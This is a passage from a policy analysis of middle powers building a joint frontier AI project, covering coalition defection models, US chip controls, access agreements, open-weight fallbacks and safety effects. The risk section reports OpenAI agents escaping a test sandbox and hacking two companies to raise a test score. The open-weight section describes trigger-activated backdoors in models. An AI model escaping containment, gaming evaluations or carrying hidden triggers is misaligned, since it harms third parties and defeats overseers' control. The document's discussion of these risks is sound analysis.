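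Abecassis and colleagues recommend an agreement that protects what each member brings and sets rules for sharing what members develop together, including trade secrets. States could join at different levels, and fewer would see the most sensitive work. Brookings proposes forbidding members from passing shared assets to outsiders, while leaving them free to run their own projects with American or Chinese companies. Such rules would make leaks less likely, but a state that cannot see how the model works could not rebuild it, so it would be paying to depend on France or Germany instead of the United States.

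### Slow joint decisions

If every member has a veto, each additional member makes agreement less likely. Suppose seven states each have a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, independently of one another. All seven will agree only 48% of the time, but at least five will agree 97% of the time.

FCAS had no independent body to settle disputes, so they went to the French president and the German chancellor. Fiott argues that this can make matters worse, because leaders decide according to the politics of the moment. In RUSI's account of the last attempts to save the aircraft, the governments promised a joint statement by Christmas 2025 but did not produce one. The Munich Security Conference ended without a conclusion on the aircraft, and another attempt in mid-April appears to have failed. Macron and Merz took the final decision on 5 June, at a summit in Montenegro.

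Germany still has no replacement. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, plans to choose by the end of March 2027 between GCAP and a new European project that would include Spain and perhaps Sweden's Saab. He has ruled out a purely German aircraft. A ten-month delay matters less for a fighter that may not enter service until the early 2040s than for AI, where the world's computing capacity doubles every nine months.

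EU money is also slow for legal reasons. The EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of all 27 governments, and new sources of revenue also need national ratification. From 2028, repayments on the EU's pandemic borrowing will take up part of the budget. Brookings suggests using public purchasing instead, since EU public bodies already spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. Committing 0.5% of that to jointly developed AI would provide €10 billion a year, as much as all the public money on offer for the seven gigafactories. Trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers but have exceptions for security.

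Brookings would also let a large majority decide major spending, with no vetoes, and leave technical choices to professionals. Abecassis and colleagues similarly want governments to supervise the leaders but leave them free to act. CERN's members already decide their budget by a two-thirds vote, so majority voting can work. But CERN's largest contributor pays only about €260 million a year. Germany might not accept being outvoted over tens of billions, and a state that loses an important vote can threaten to leave.

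### When a member leaves

A simple model shows why one departure can lead to others. A state stays in the project if

p × v − c > b

where p is the chance that the project succeeds, v is the value of secure access to its model, c is what the state still has to pay, and b is the value of the best separate deal it could get from Washington.

For a hypothetical state, v is $200 billion, c is $40 billion and b is $30 billion. While all the members are in, p is 0.4. If another member quits and takes its money and researchers with it, p falls to 0.3. The remaining members could respond by making each state pay a deposit of $15 billion, which it loses if it leaves.

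| Situation | Staying is worth | Leaving is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members in, p = 0.4 | 0.4 × 200 − 40 = 40 | 30 | The state stays |
| Another member has quit, p = 0.3 | 0.3 × 200 − 40 = 20 | 30 | The state leaves |
| The same, with a deposit of 15 | 20 | 30 − 15 = 15 | The state stays |

Without a deposit, the state leaves once the chance of success falls below 35%, but a deposit keeps it in until the chance falls below 27.5%. The deposit need not be an extra expense, because it can be the first 15 of the 40 the state has agreed to pay.

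The deposit also raises what Washington must offer to break up the coalition. If several members are all like this one and there are no deposits, the United States only has to offer one of them a deal worth a little more than 40, because once that state leaves, the others will take the 30 already on offer. With deposits, it would have to offer the first defector more than 55, and the others would still stay.

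Leicht expects the United States to try to draw members away from a joint project, perhaps by offering a close ally large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. Leicht's remedy is for members to commit most of their money, staff and access to infrastructure in a form that a defector cannot take back. They would have to do this early, because a member has the most left to contribute at the start and so gains the most by leaving then. The partners in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) had assigned billions of euros to it, but much of the estimated €80–100 billion cost was still unspent when they stopped.

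If the project is failing for technical reasons, a deposit can keep states paying for something worth less than the alternative. The treaty could return the deposits if a large majority voted to close the project. A large deposit may also deter hesitant states from joining, and the states with the best alternatives in Washington are likely to be the most hesitant.

### Who might join

Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would be reliable members of a joint effort because all three depend heavily on American security guarantees, and Britain seems the ally most likely to get a special exemption. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, with Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand cooperating. South Korea's absence would be a serious loss, since it makes much of the memory that AI chips need.

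Brookings would start with the states Leicht leaves out, building a first joint project around Japan's Noetra, with South Korea as a second anchor and Europe supplying money, customers and research. Its plan differs from Leicht's partly because it aims for industrial AI for places such as hospitals, power grids and railways, which would alarm Washington less than a rival to OpenAI. But Brookings acknowledges that Japan and South Korea have unresolved concerns about trust and technology transfer.

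What governments have said and done supports some of Leicht's list:

- Britain responded to the June cut-off by asking Washington for an exemption, as Leicht would predict. But it is building a fighter with Japan and Italy and wants Germany to join, so it is willing to share expensive technology with other middle powers.
- Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for AI, before the EU did.
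- Canada is investing in Cohere as it merges with a German company, which is some way from committing to a joint frontier project.
- France has promoted a joint effort with India, which is not on Leicht's list at all.

The EU may be less dependable than Leicht assumes. It signed Pax Silica in late June 2026, within weeks of the cut-off and despite initial French opposition. Only seven of its 27 member states launched the joint laboratory. A plan that counts the EU as one member therefore leaves out a difficult negotiation among governments that disagree about how much to rely on Washington.

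Membership of Pax Silica may become an obstacle. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which Brookings quotes, telling partners they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint AI project among allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

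### American control of chips

Any such coalition would need American permission to buy most of its chips. Leicht doubts that the United States would restrict its best models and still sell unlimited chips to a project that aimed to reproduce them. The United States already has the legal powers to limit chip sales, one American company dominates the supply, and enough American customers would buy whatever the coalition could not.

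Washington also has milder options. Brookings lists conditions on chip licences, stricter rules on what customers may do with rented computers, pressure through security ties, and tariffs on semiconductors under Section 232, which allows them on national security grounds. In 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. A coalition planning four years of purchases would have to allow for US restrictions being tightened or loosened.

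Leicht points out that the United States might treat its allies worse than it treats China. Some American officials worry that refusing to sell chips to China would push it to develop its own more quickly. The middle powers are much further from replacing Nvidia, so Washington has less reason to worry that refusing them would have the same effect. Their main protection is Nvidia, which wants many customers and has more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. They are also protected because many Americans would not expect the project to succeed, but that protection would disappear just as the project began to do well.

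In the model of defection, Washington could lower p for every member by refusing chips to the project and, at the same time, raise b for one state by exempting it from the controls. If p fell to 0.3 and the hypothetical state's best separate deal rose to 40, staying would be worth 20 and leaving 25, so it would leave despite its deposit.

Brookings recommends stockpiling chips before any ban, joint purchasing, making computing work easy to move between data centres, and supporting chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung. It says these measures would not close the gap in frontier computing.

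### The counter-threat

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would restrict supplies that American AI companies need if the United States stopped chip sales to the project. The most important are the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The coalition could also restrict raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips.

The aim is to put pressure on Nvidia as well as the White House. Nvidia sells chips that Taiwan's TSMC makes on ASML's machines, so it would lose business if TSMC could not expand, and would have a strong reason to lobby for the project. The coalition would ask only that the United States keep selling it chips. American officials who thought the project hopeless might tolerate it rather than risk their own supply.

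The threat could fail for several reasons. Refusing to sell lithography machines would work slowly because the factories that already have them would keep producing chips, while the coalition would stop receiving new chips at once. Withholding spare parts and repairs could hurt the factories sooner, but those factories also make the chips the coalition wants to buy. The damage would fall first on Taiwan and South Korea, which have done nothing wrong and whose help the coalition needs.

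The United States also has some control over the machines. American export rules already cover some foreign-made semiconductor equipment that uses American technology, according to Brookings. ASML's most advanced machines also need light sources that the company makes in California, and Washington could threaten to withhold them.

The Dutch government would also have to carry out the threat. ASML would lose sales and the Netherlands would face American pressure over trade and defence, while the whole coalition would benefit, so the free-riding problem arises again. The Netherlands would therefore be an obvious state for Washington to buy off, and without it the coalition would have little left to threaten with. The other members could promise to compensate ASML, but nobody would know whether they meant it until the dispute began.

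South Korea has even less reason to take part. Its memory-chip makers earn a great deal from the AI boom, and the country relies on American troops for its defence. If Leicht is right that South Korea would probably stay out of the coalition, the other members could not threaten to cut off the supply of memory chips.

Brookings opposes using these supplies as a threat because doing so would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers to encourage restraint by making mutual dependence more visible. That is safer while relations are tolerable, but it offers a project little protection if Washington has already decided to stop it. Leicht calls the shield "a highly risky bet" and admits that a coalition that used its hold over chip production to protect a laboratory could not also use it to bargain for access to American models.

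## Alternatives to building a frontier model

The argument for a sovereign model also depends on there being no cheaper way to get the same protection. A government could instead negotiate access to American models, keep copies of open-weight ones, spread its work among suppliers, control something the United States needs, or concentrate on using AI well. None of these need cost anywhere near the $500 billion that Leicht budgets for a frontier project. How much protection they give depends largely on how the technology develops.

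### The Carnegie scenarios

Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues think a middle power's choice should depend on how fast the frontier advances and on how much better the leading models are than open-weight models and other inexpensive substitutes, which they call the "frontier premium". Combining the two variables gives four scenarios.

| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
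| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that rivals cannot copy. The leaders learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret, and Chinese models fall further behind. Washington then has both a reason and the power to restrict the best models. Money would not be enough to secure access if Washington refused to sell, so the Carnegie article advises some middle powers to find a position in the supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

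In the Tiered Access scenario, the best models are far ahead but improve slowly, so a government has time to negotiate for a high tier of access, and the agreement stays useful for years. In Transform or Die, almost anyone can get a strong model, and the economies that reorganise around AI fastest pull ahead. In Adopt for Advantage, countries also benefit from using AI well, but starting late does less damage.

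The two variables are linked, as the Carnegie article acknowledges. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every T months, and open models are m months behind. The best models can then handle tasks

2^(m/T)

times as long. Mozilla's September 2026 edition puts the lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time of closed models at 5.5 months, using data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete. That gives a ratio of 1.74. If closed models doubled every two months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 4.6. Faster progress therefore raises the premium even if open developers fall no further behind in time.

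For general use, late 2026 looks most like Transform or Die. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much, and that both open and closed models could do tasks of under eight hours. But the data company Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) reports that an open-weight model was the best buy at only 3% of price points in October, down from 41% in June. By October, closed models were the better buy even at most low prices.

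A cheap closed model reduces the frontier premium for an ordinary buyer, but the US government can cut off access to it as easily as to an expensive one. A government worried about losing access should compare the best model with the best one it could keep using if that happened. The gap also varies by use. A country could be in Transform or Die for office work and close to Chokepoint World for cyber defence, where open models are further behind.

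### Access agreements

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers partner with frontier companies to build secure data centres on their own soil in return for guaranteed access. If the company pays for construction, the host's main costs are land, grid connections and any subsidies it offers. The deal protects the host against ordinary commercial risks, such as rationing when chips are scarce. It could also stop the company from excluding the host from an early release, as Anthropic excluded Britain's AI Security Institute in September.

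A contract with an AI company gives much less protection against Washington. No contract with Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 running in June, because a company cannot promise to disobey its own government. Forethought responds that foreign data centres strengthen AI companies' bargaining position with the US government. That may be true of a company with much of its capacity abroad, but all of Europe has only about 5% of the world's computing capacity. Forethought also proposes buying shares in AI companies once they are listed. Shares would bring in money if the companies prospered, but a minority shareholder could not overrule an export-control order.

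A government that wants protection from Washington has to negotiate with it. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls this strategy "alignment" and says it can be the most rational option for states with acute security threats or limited technical capacity. These states get the best technology quickly and avoid the cost of developing it. But they have few options if American priorities change, and may have to accept American standards and rules they dislike.

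### What the United States offers

American offers cover technology sales and supply-chain security. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" export packages, in which a group of American companies sells chips, data centres, models and applications together. Leicht argued in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should import American AI, and also co-wrote a proposal for a US programme to promote such exports to allies.

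Pax Silica, the main supply-chain pact, had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings. It covers minerals, chips, computing infrastructure and models. A wider group of 35 states signed the US AI Opportunity Statement in June. The draft State Department letter warning partners against conflicting initiatives was addressed to those 35. Kazakhstan had both signed Pax Silica and joined China's new AI organisation.

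Brookings thinks the pact can help its members resist Chinese pressure, but the pact did not protect them from American pressure. Japan and South Korea had signed before the June directive, and their users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Bilateral deals can be fragile too. The United States signed a technology agreement with Britain in September 2025 and paused it three months later over unrelated trade disputes.

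Allies may get better terms from the United States now than later. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on Carnegie research, argues that American leadership gives Washington a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads. As long as good Chinese models are free to download, the United States has a reason to offer allies attractive terms. In Chokepoint World, that reason would largely disappear. An ally should therefore ask now for specific promises, such as a notice period before any cut-off and an exemption for hospitals and security agencies.

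### Foreign open-weight models

A state can also download the best open-weight models and keep enough chips to run them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes if each is compressed to four bits. Sixteen Nvidia B200 chips have about 3 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and the text that users send. At Leicht's upper price of $100,000 per chip, the chips for one copy would cost $1.6 million. For $1 billion, a state could buy enough chips to run 625 copies, and could use the chips for other work until it needed to run the model.

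Open models protect against a cut-off of closed models, and they would be useful replacements. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Businesses already use open models on a large scale. Fireworks, a company that runs them for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March.

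The main weakness of relying on a copy of an open model is that it becomes outdated. Suppose the leading models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the copy can. If that task length kept doubling every 5.5 months and no new open model appeared, they could handle tasks nearly 8 times as long as the copy could a year later. The copy would provide enough time to arrange an alternative, but it would not be a permanent solution.

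Chinese models also raise several security questions, which need different answers:

- **Data.** A Chinese company's chatbot app sends users' questions to the company, but a model running on a ministry's own isolated servers sends nothing abroad.
- **Hidden behaviour.** A developer could train a model to act normally until it meets a particular phrase or date, and then write insecure code. Nobody can yet rule this out by inspecting the weights. The danger is greatest for agents that can change other systems, so a government should limit what such agents may do and check their work with a model from another country.
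- **Political bias.** A model may follow Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan. Further training can change this, though testers may not find every case.

Brookings recommends that states use Chinese or American open-weight models wherever they can adapt them safely and cheaply, rather than duplicate them "for symbolic reasons". But it says regulators and insurers may reject a Chinese system in a power grid or hospital, however cheap it is. Grid operators and hospitals could instead keep a downloaded copy of Mistral's Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo.

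### Two suppliers and a fallback

A commentary in The Korea Times argues that if governments can switch easily between frontier models, restricting access to any one of them has much less strategic value. Keeping a second supplier is fairly cheap. An organisation has to store its data in a form that both suppliers' models can use, test its important tasks on both, and practise switching.

Buying from several suppliers gives limited protection because all three leading developers are American. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer has a 5% chance each year of losing any one supplier for that company's own reasons, and a separate 3% chance that the US government restricts them all. With one supplier, the customer has about an 8% chance of losing all service. A second supplier reduces this to 3.2%, but a third only reduces it to 3.0%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the US government,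 and only a model outside its control can reduce that risk.

In June 2026 the US government intervened with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies' older models stayed available, so a second supplier would still have helped with most work, but not with work that needed the newest cyber capabilities.

### Chokepoints as bargaining power

Winter-Levy and colleagues consider control of a supply-chain chokepoint valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. A chokepoint usually also makes money, even if a government never uses it to bargain. But chokepoints are hard to acquire quickly. The Carnegie article gives the example of Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s and needed decades to reach its present position. Leicht told the podcast High Variance that middle powers may have only a few years to act.

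Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, argues that neither shared values nor strategic logic has kept alliances stable, so they need "hard leverage and mutual dependency". Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, similarly advises the EU to make the United States depend on it in return, while using smaller models for work that doesn't need the best ones. *The Future’s Not Set* proposes that allies pool their chokepoints to bargain for frontier access before they consider paying for a frontier project.

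Bargaining for access is probably easier than using the same chokepoints to protect a joint laboratory. American companies want to sell access to their models, so they would lobby for the deal, whereas a joint laboratory would be asking Washington to supply a competitor. But refusing to sell lithography machines works slowly, so that chokepoint is more useful for securing a promise in advance than for reversing a cut-off. A coalition would also have to agree on which members got access first, and those with the strongest chokepoints might do better by bargaining alone.

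### Spending on adoption

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that countries without their own frontier models will by default get the risks of AI and few of the benefits. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Most of the money would go on work such as training staff, organising data and changing procedures, much of which would keep its value if a country changed models.

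Ukraine shows that a state can greatly improve its services with technology it mostly did not invent. It rose from 102nd to fifth in the world in digital government services, according to the Ukrainian foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). It relied largely on ordinary software rather than frontier AI, but the skills involved are similar.

Adopting AI without a fallback makes a country richer but easier to threaten. Forethought also claims that heavy use protects a country because AI companies would lose more by cutting it off, but the country would lose even more than the companies. If a country pays $10 billion a year for AI that is worth $50 billion to it, a cut-off would cost the supplier $10 billion a year in revenue and the country $40 billion a year in net benefit.

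A newer proposal by Leicht would combine European industrial data and expertise with American models. Leicht expects each side to need the other, so that both share the gains. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that whoever controls the computing and models will take most of the value, and that the plan would only shift Europe's dependence from cloud services to manufacturing.

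Competition among American developers should give a German machine maker a good bargaining position at first. Once its production line depends on one developer's agents, switching becomes expensive and the manufacturer loses bargaining power. It can reduce this risk by keeping ownership of its data and refusing exclusive contracts. Caffarra's remedy, a complete European stack, would face the same shortage of money and chips as any other frontier project.

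### Enough capacity to keep a choice

Brookings argues that middle powers need enough joint capacity that no single supplier or government can halt their most important AI systems. It rejects both complete self-sufficiency and reliance on access alone. Under what it calls "modular sovereignty", countries would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, data centres and testing, and keep control of applications at home. They would still buy from American companies and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

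This aim is modest but would still be expensive. Brookings estimates that a credible effort in industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that available European and national schemes can provide only tens of billions. Its estimate is the same order of magnitude as Leicht's, though it also covers semiconductors, energy and the adaptation of industry. The first EU gigafactories are not due to start operating until about mid-2028, which may be too late if Leicht is right about how soon governments must act.

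Critics of half measures think such a plan could leave its members as dependent as before. *The Future's Not Set* reports Leicht's view that nobody has really tried sovereign AI, because governments use the term for subsidies and distilled models. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* questions the goal of autonomy itself, arguing that AI will frustrate attempts to achieve it and may widen the gap between middle and great powers.

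Partial capacity would not replace a model like Mythos 5, as the critics say, but the Brookings plan does not depend on replacing one. A hospital network that can move its work to another model within a week is better off than one that cannot, even if neither is in a country with a frontier developer. Brookings points out that switching gets harder as data builds up in one company's systems and staff learn its products. The cheapest parts of its plan, portable data and a tested fallback, are therefore also the most urgent. Governments can pay for both without first agreeing on joint training runs.

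### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's chokepoint is the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. Britain has no chokepoint as strong. The Cambridge company Arm designs processors used throughout the industry, but its main owner is Japanese and its largest customers already have licences. Britain's AI Security Institute has unusual expertise in testing models, but Anthropic could still launch a model without the institute's involvement.

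| Scenario | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Offer secure memory supplies for secure access | Join states that have chokepoints |
| Tiered Access | Seek the same bargain for companies as well as the state | Use defence and intelligence ties to get a high tier |
| Transform or Die | Put adapted open models into factories quickly | Reorganise services and government quickly |
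| Adopt for Advantage | Do the same, with more time to test | Do the same, with more time to test |

If South Korea withheld memory chips, the effect would be felt sooner than if the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, because every new AI chip needs memory. But the third big memory maker, Micron, is American, and would gain customers if Korean supplies became unreliable. South Korea also depends on American troops, so offering guaranteed supply is safer than threatening to cut it off. The June directive made no exception for Korean members of Project Glasswing, so South Korea would need a promise from the US government as well as from Anthropic. If the premium stays small, South Korea's planned $3.5 billion frontier programme will be harder to justify than spending on factories that use open models.

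Britain has less to offer on its own. Its request for an exemption in June did not succeed, and its intelligence ties might secure access for security agencies but not for hospitals or businesses. It therefore has more to gain from a coalition, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges it to help build one. Members that control chokepoints would want something in return, perhaps testing expertise or research staff. In the meantime, Britain could prepare a fallback without anyone's agreement. The 10,000 chips would cost $1 billion, less than its existing £1.1 billion AI plan.

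## Effects of another frontier developer on AI risk

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims people intend.

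A joint project by middle powers would be one more developer with these unsolved problems. Whether it made the world safer or more dangerous would depend mostly on how good its models became.

### Pressure to hurry

A developer's lead over its nearest rival is roughly how long it can delay a model for safety reasons without being overtaken. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as writing in November that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months. A joint project a year behind the leaders would put little extra pressure on them because they already have closer rivals.

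Another frontier developer could matter more if the American companies agreed to slow down together. They could delay only until the best developer outside the agreement caught up. Suppose that developer is Chinese and nine months behind. A joint project that stayed outside the agreement and was three months behind would cut the possible delay from nine months to three, while one a year behind would not change it. The possible delay may already be short, since the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in early December.

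Announcing the project could also make other developers hurry, even before it had a good model. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by making rivals copy its safety practices. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place. On this view, a $500 billion project would speed up the race even if its founders promised to be careful. The €1 billion European laboratory is probably too small to have that effect.

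The project's staff would also be under pressure to move quickly. According to The Decoder, Amodei, Pachocki and other senior AI researchers signed a statement saying that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A developer that is behind can save time by skipping tests, and governments that had promised voters a frontier model would want to see one. Skipping tests is less dangerous while the models are weak, but the temptation would probably be strongest as the project neared the frontier.

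### Theft and countermeasures

Keeping a copy of the weights in every member state would increase the risk of theft. If spies had a hypothetical 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site, their chance of stealing them from at least one of seven independent sites would be about 13%. A new organisation would also have to protect those sites against the best intelligence services. Even Anthropic, which has been protecting valuable models for years, delayed pretraining its next model partly to improve the security of its weights.

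A thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than Kimi, which anyone can download. Theft is a serious risk only if the project's model is close to the frontier or has some unusual ability, such as finding software flaws, and the risk fades as other models catch up. In a post on AI policy, OpenAI wrote that it expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier.

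Foreign governments might also act against the project. The United States could deny it chips, and China could try to steal its weights or sabotage its data centres. The essay *Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers a more extreme case, in which other countries try to get the leading country's weights by threatening war or a cutoff of chipmaking components. It argues that such threats are less likely against a consortium of governments, because it would have more military power and fewer potential adversaries, and could include the whole chip supply chain.

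That argument applies much better to a consortium that includes the United States. A European and Canadian project would have ASML's lithography machines but would still depend on Nvidia and TSMC. It would be most vulnerable as it approached the frontier, when rivals would have the most reason to stop it and it might not yet have a model that could help it defend itself. There is little evidence on how Beijing would react. Washington's two interventions in June 2026 showed that it is willing to restrict AI, but both concerned American models, so it remains unclear how it would treat an allied developer.

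### Spreading power

The main safety argument for another developer is that a few companies or governments should not control the most powerful AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that competition between developers helps prevent a concentration of power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* raises the possibility that the leading country could become a dictatorship. A government whose AI could do the work of officials, soldiers and researchers would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

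A joint project could reduce this danger only if its models were good enough to compete with the leader's, or at least to defend against them. A model a year behind might help a ministry cope if it lost access to foreign models, but it would do little to restrain a government that had the newest model. Chinese open-weight models already give others some of this power.

Public ownership could also remove some commercial pressure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic wants to slow the AI race while it is winning and preparing to list on the stock market. A government laboratory would have few customers to lose if it delayed a model.

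But governments have their own reasons to hurry, as the history of nuclear weapons shows. A coalition that feared another American cut-off would want its model soon, and its armed forces might want capabilities that a company would refuse to sell. Private partners have also promised most of the joint European laboratory's initial funding. Even a very cautious public project would do little for safety if other developers built all the dangerous models.

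### Testing and negotiating

Expertise is the benefit that depends least on reaching the frontier. People who have trained a large model know how problems arise during training, which outsiders often can't see by testing the finished product. A medium-sized project could give people this experience. They would still need access to the leading developers' models, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU had to wait three months for access to one.

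Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so that they can check its training processes as well as its models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Middle powers could ask to supply some of the evaluators, which would cost far less than building a competing model.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 blueprint for a joint project, thinks middle powers should also build models. He told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that Canada is too small to have influence alone, and that it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude it is too late to catch up. An article in Just Security argues that middle powers have little control over the most extreme risk from advanced AI, whether or not they build.

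A frontier model would give a state a seat in negotiations only if the model were good enough that an agreement without that state would not work. Gaining a seat this way is an uncomfortable argument for safety, since the project would gain influence by becoming able to do harm. The Netherlands has a different claim to a seat, because any agreement that limits chips would need its help in controlling lithography machines.

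### One laboratory with exclusive rights

Some researchers would avoid a race by allowing only one developer. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a highly secure international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to train the most advanced models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work. Member states would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing power, require cloud companies to enforce the ban, and restrict chip exports to states that refused to join.

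MAGIC would start by trying to build models that were provably safe and no more capable than existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable, and if it couldn't prove them safe, it would stop. *Taking control* (2023), which describes the same consortium, argues that the worldwide limit on computing would let it work without having to race other developers.

Middle powers could not create MAGIC by themselves, because its ban would have to cover the leading developers. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion it, perhaps after the United States and a few other states had introduced national bans. Other states would join in return for a share of the benefits and some influence over a technology they could not otherwise shape. The paper does not examine whether governments would agree to any of this.

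Unless the founders chose a much higher threshold than the paper suggested, middle powers such as France and Switzerland would have to give up making even the models they have now. The paper suggested 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, based on the models of 2023, and said the threshold might have to fall as training became more efficient. Switzerland's Apertus took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train, by the usual estimate of six per weight for each token of training text. Mistral's Large 4 took about twenty times the suggested threshold.

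In the same paper, Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting research before sharing it, even with member states. If researchers found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, others could use it to make the largest models much more powerful. The joint European laboratory plans to publish its research, so it could help the leading developers advance faster without approaching the frontier itself.

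### The Intelsat model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) assumes that no international project can work unless the United States wants it. The United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a global system of communications satellites. The founders took two years to set it up, and by 1969 its satellites covered every continent.

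Members' votes depended on how much they used the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its consent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some European states. If those states withheld their support for 60 days, decisions on budgets, contracts and launches needed only another 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia.

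The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. Members also got free access to the technology, and their companies got contracts in proportion to investment only if their price and quality were competitive. This is better than the fair-return rule that has burdened European aircraft projects.

An equivalent for AI would need the United States and a few close allies. Including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but it would slow negotiations and make it harder for members to share technology with military uses. Forethought suggests that limiting membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would reduce the problem of trust. This would leave out France, Germany and Japan.

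Forethought's report does not claim that an international project is desirable. Forethought later proposed one, arguing that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Under the proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban frontier training elsewhere. For a middle power worried about relying on Washington, the value of joining would depend on whether it could hold its own copy of the weights, because the United States could easily outvote it.

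Intelsat's history also casts doubt on building a rival as a way to gain influence. European governments considered threatening to build their own satellite system, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated anyway. As Forethought points out, they have a stronger position in AI because the United States depends on companies such as ASML and TSMC. The United States depends on these companies whether or not Europe has a frontier model.

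### LawZero

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is trying to change the technology rather than who controls it. The Montreal non-profit started in 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Its "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of pursuing goals in the world. It could help with research and check what other companies' agents plan to do before they do it.

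Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that developers can build AI without hidden goals, but LawZero has not yet shown that its method works in a very capable model. At $2.70 per GPU-hour, LawZero's first $30 million would buy about 11 million GPU-hours, roughly twice what Mistral used to pretrain Large 4, with nothing left for salaries. LawZero has since won a grant from the Gates Foundation, and the Canadian government has signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer", The Logic reports.

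LawZero doesn't need any particular state to join, but its work would make the most dangerous models safer only if their developers adopted it or a law required them to. Hausenloy and colleagues call the disadvantage of using safer methods a "safety tax", and expect developers in a competitive market to favour unsafe systems that perform better. A system that checks companies' agents might avoid most of this disadvantage, since companies could keep using those agents. But if the checking system had to be nearly as capable as the agents, LawZero would need much more compute.

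| Design | Who could build the most advanced AI | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international laboratory | The United States, China and other states with large data centres or chipmakers |
| Forethought's Intelsat model | One US-led project, in the later proposal | The United States and a few allies |
| LawZero | Any developer | Leading developers, as users of its methods |
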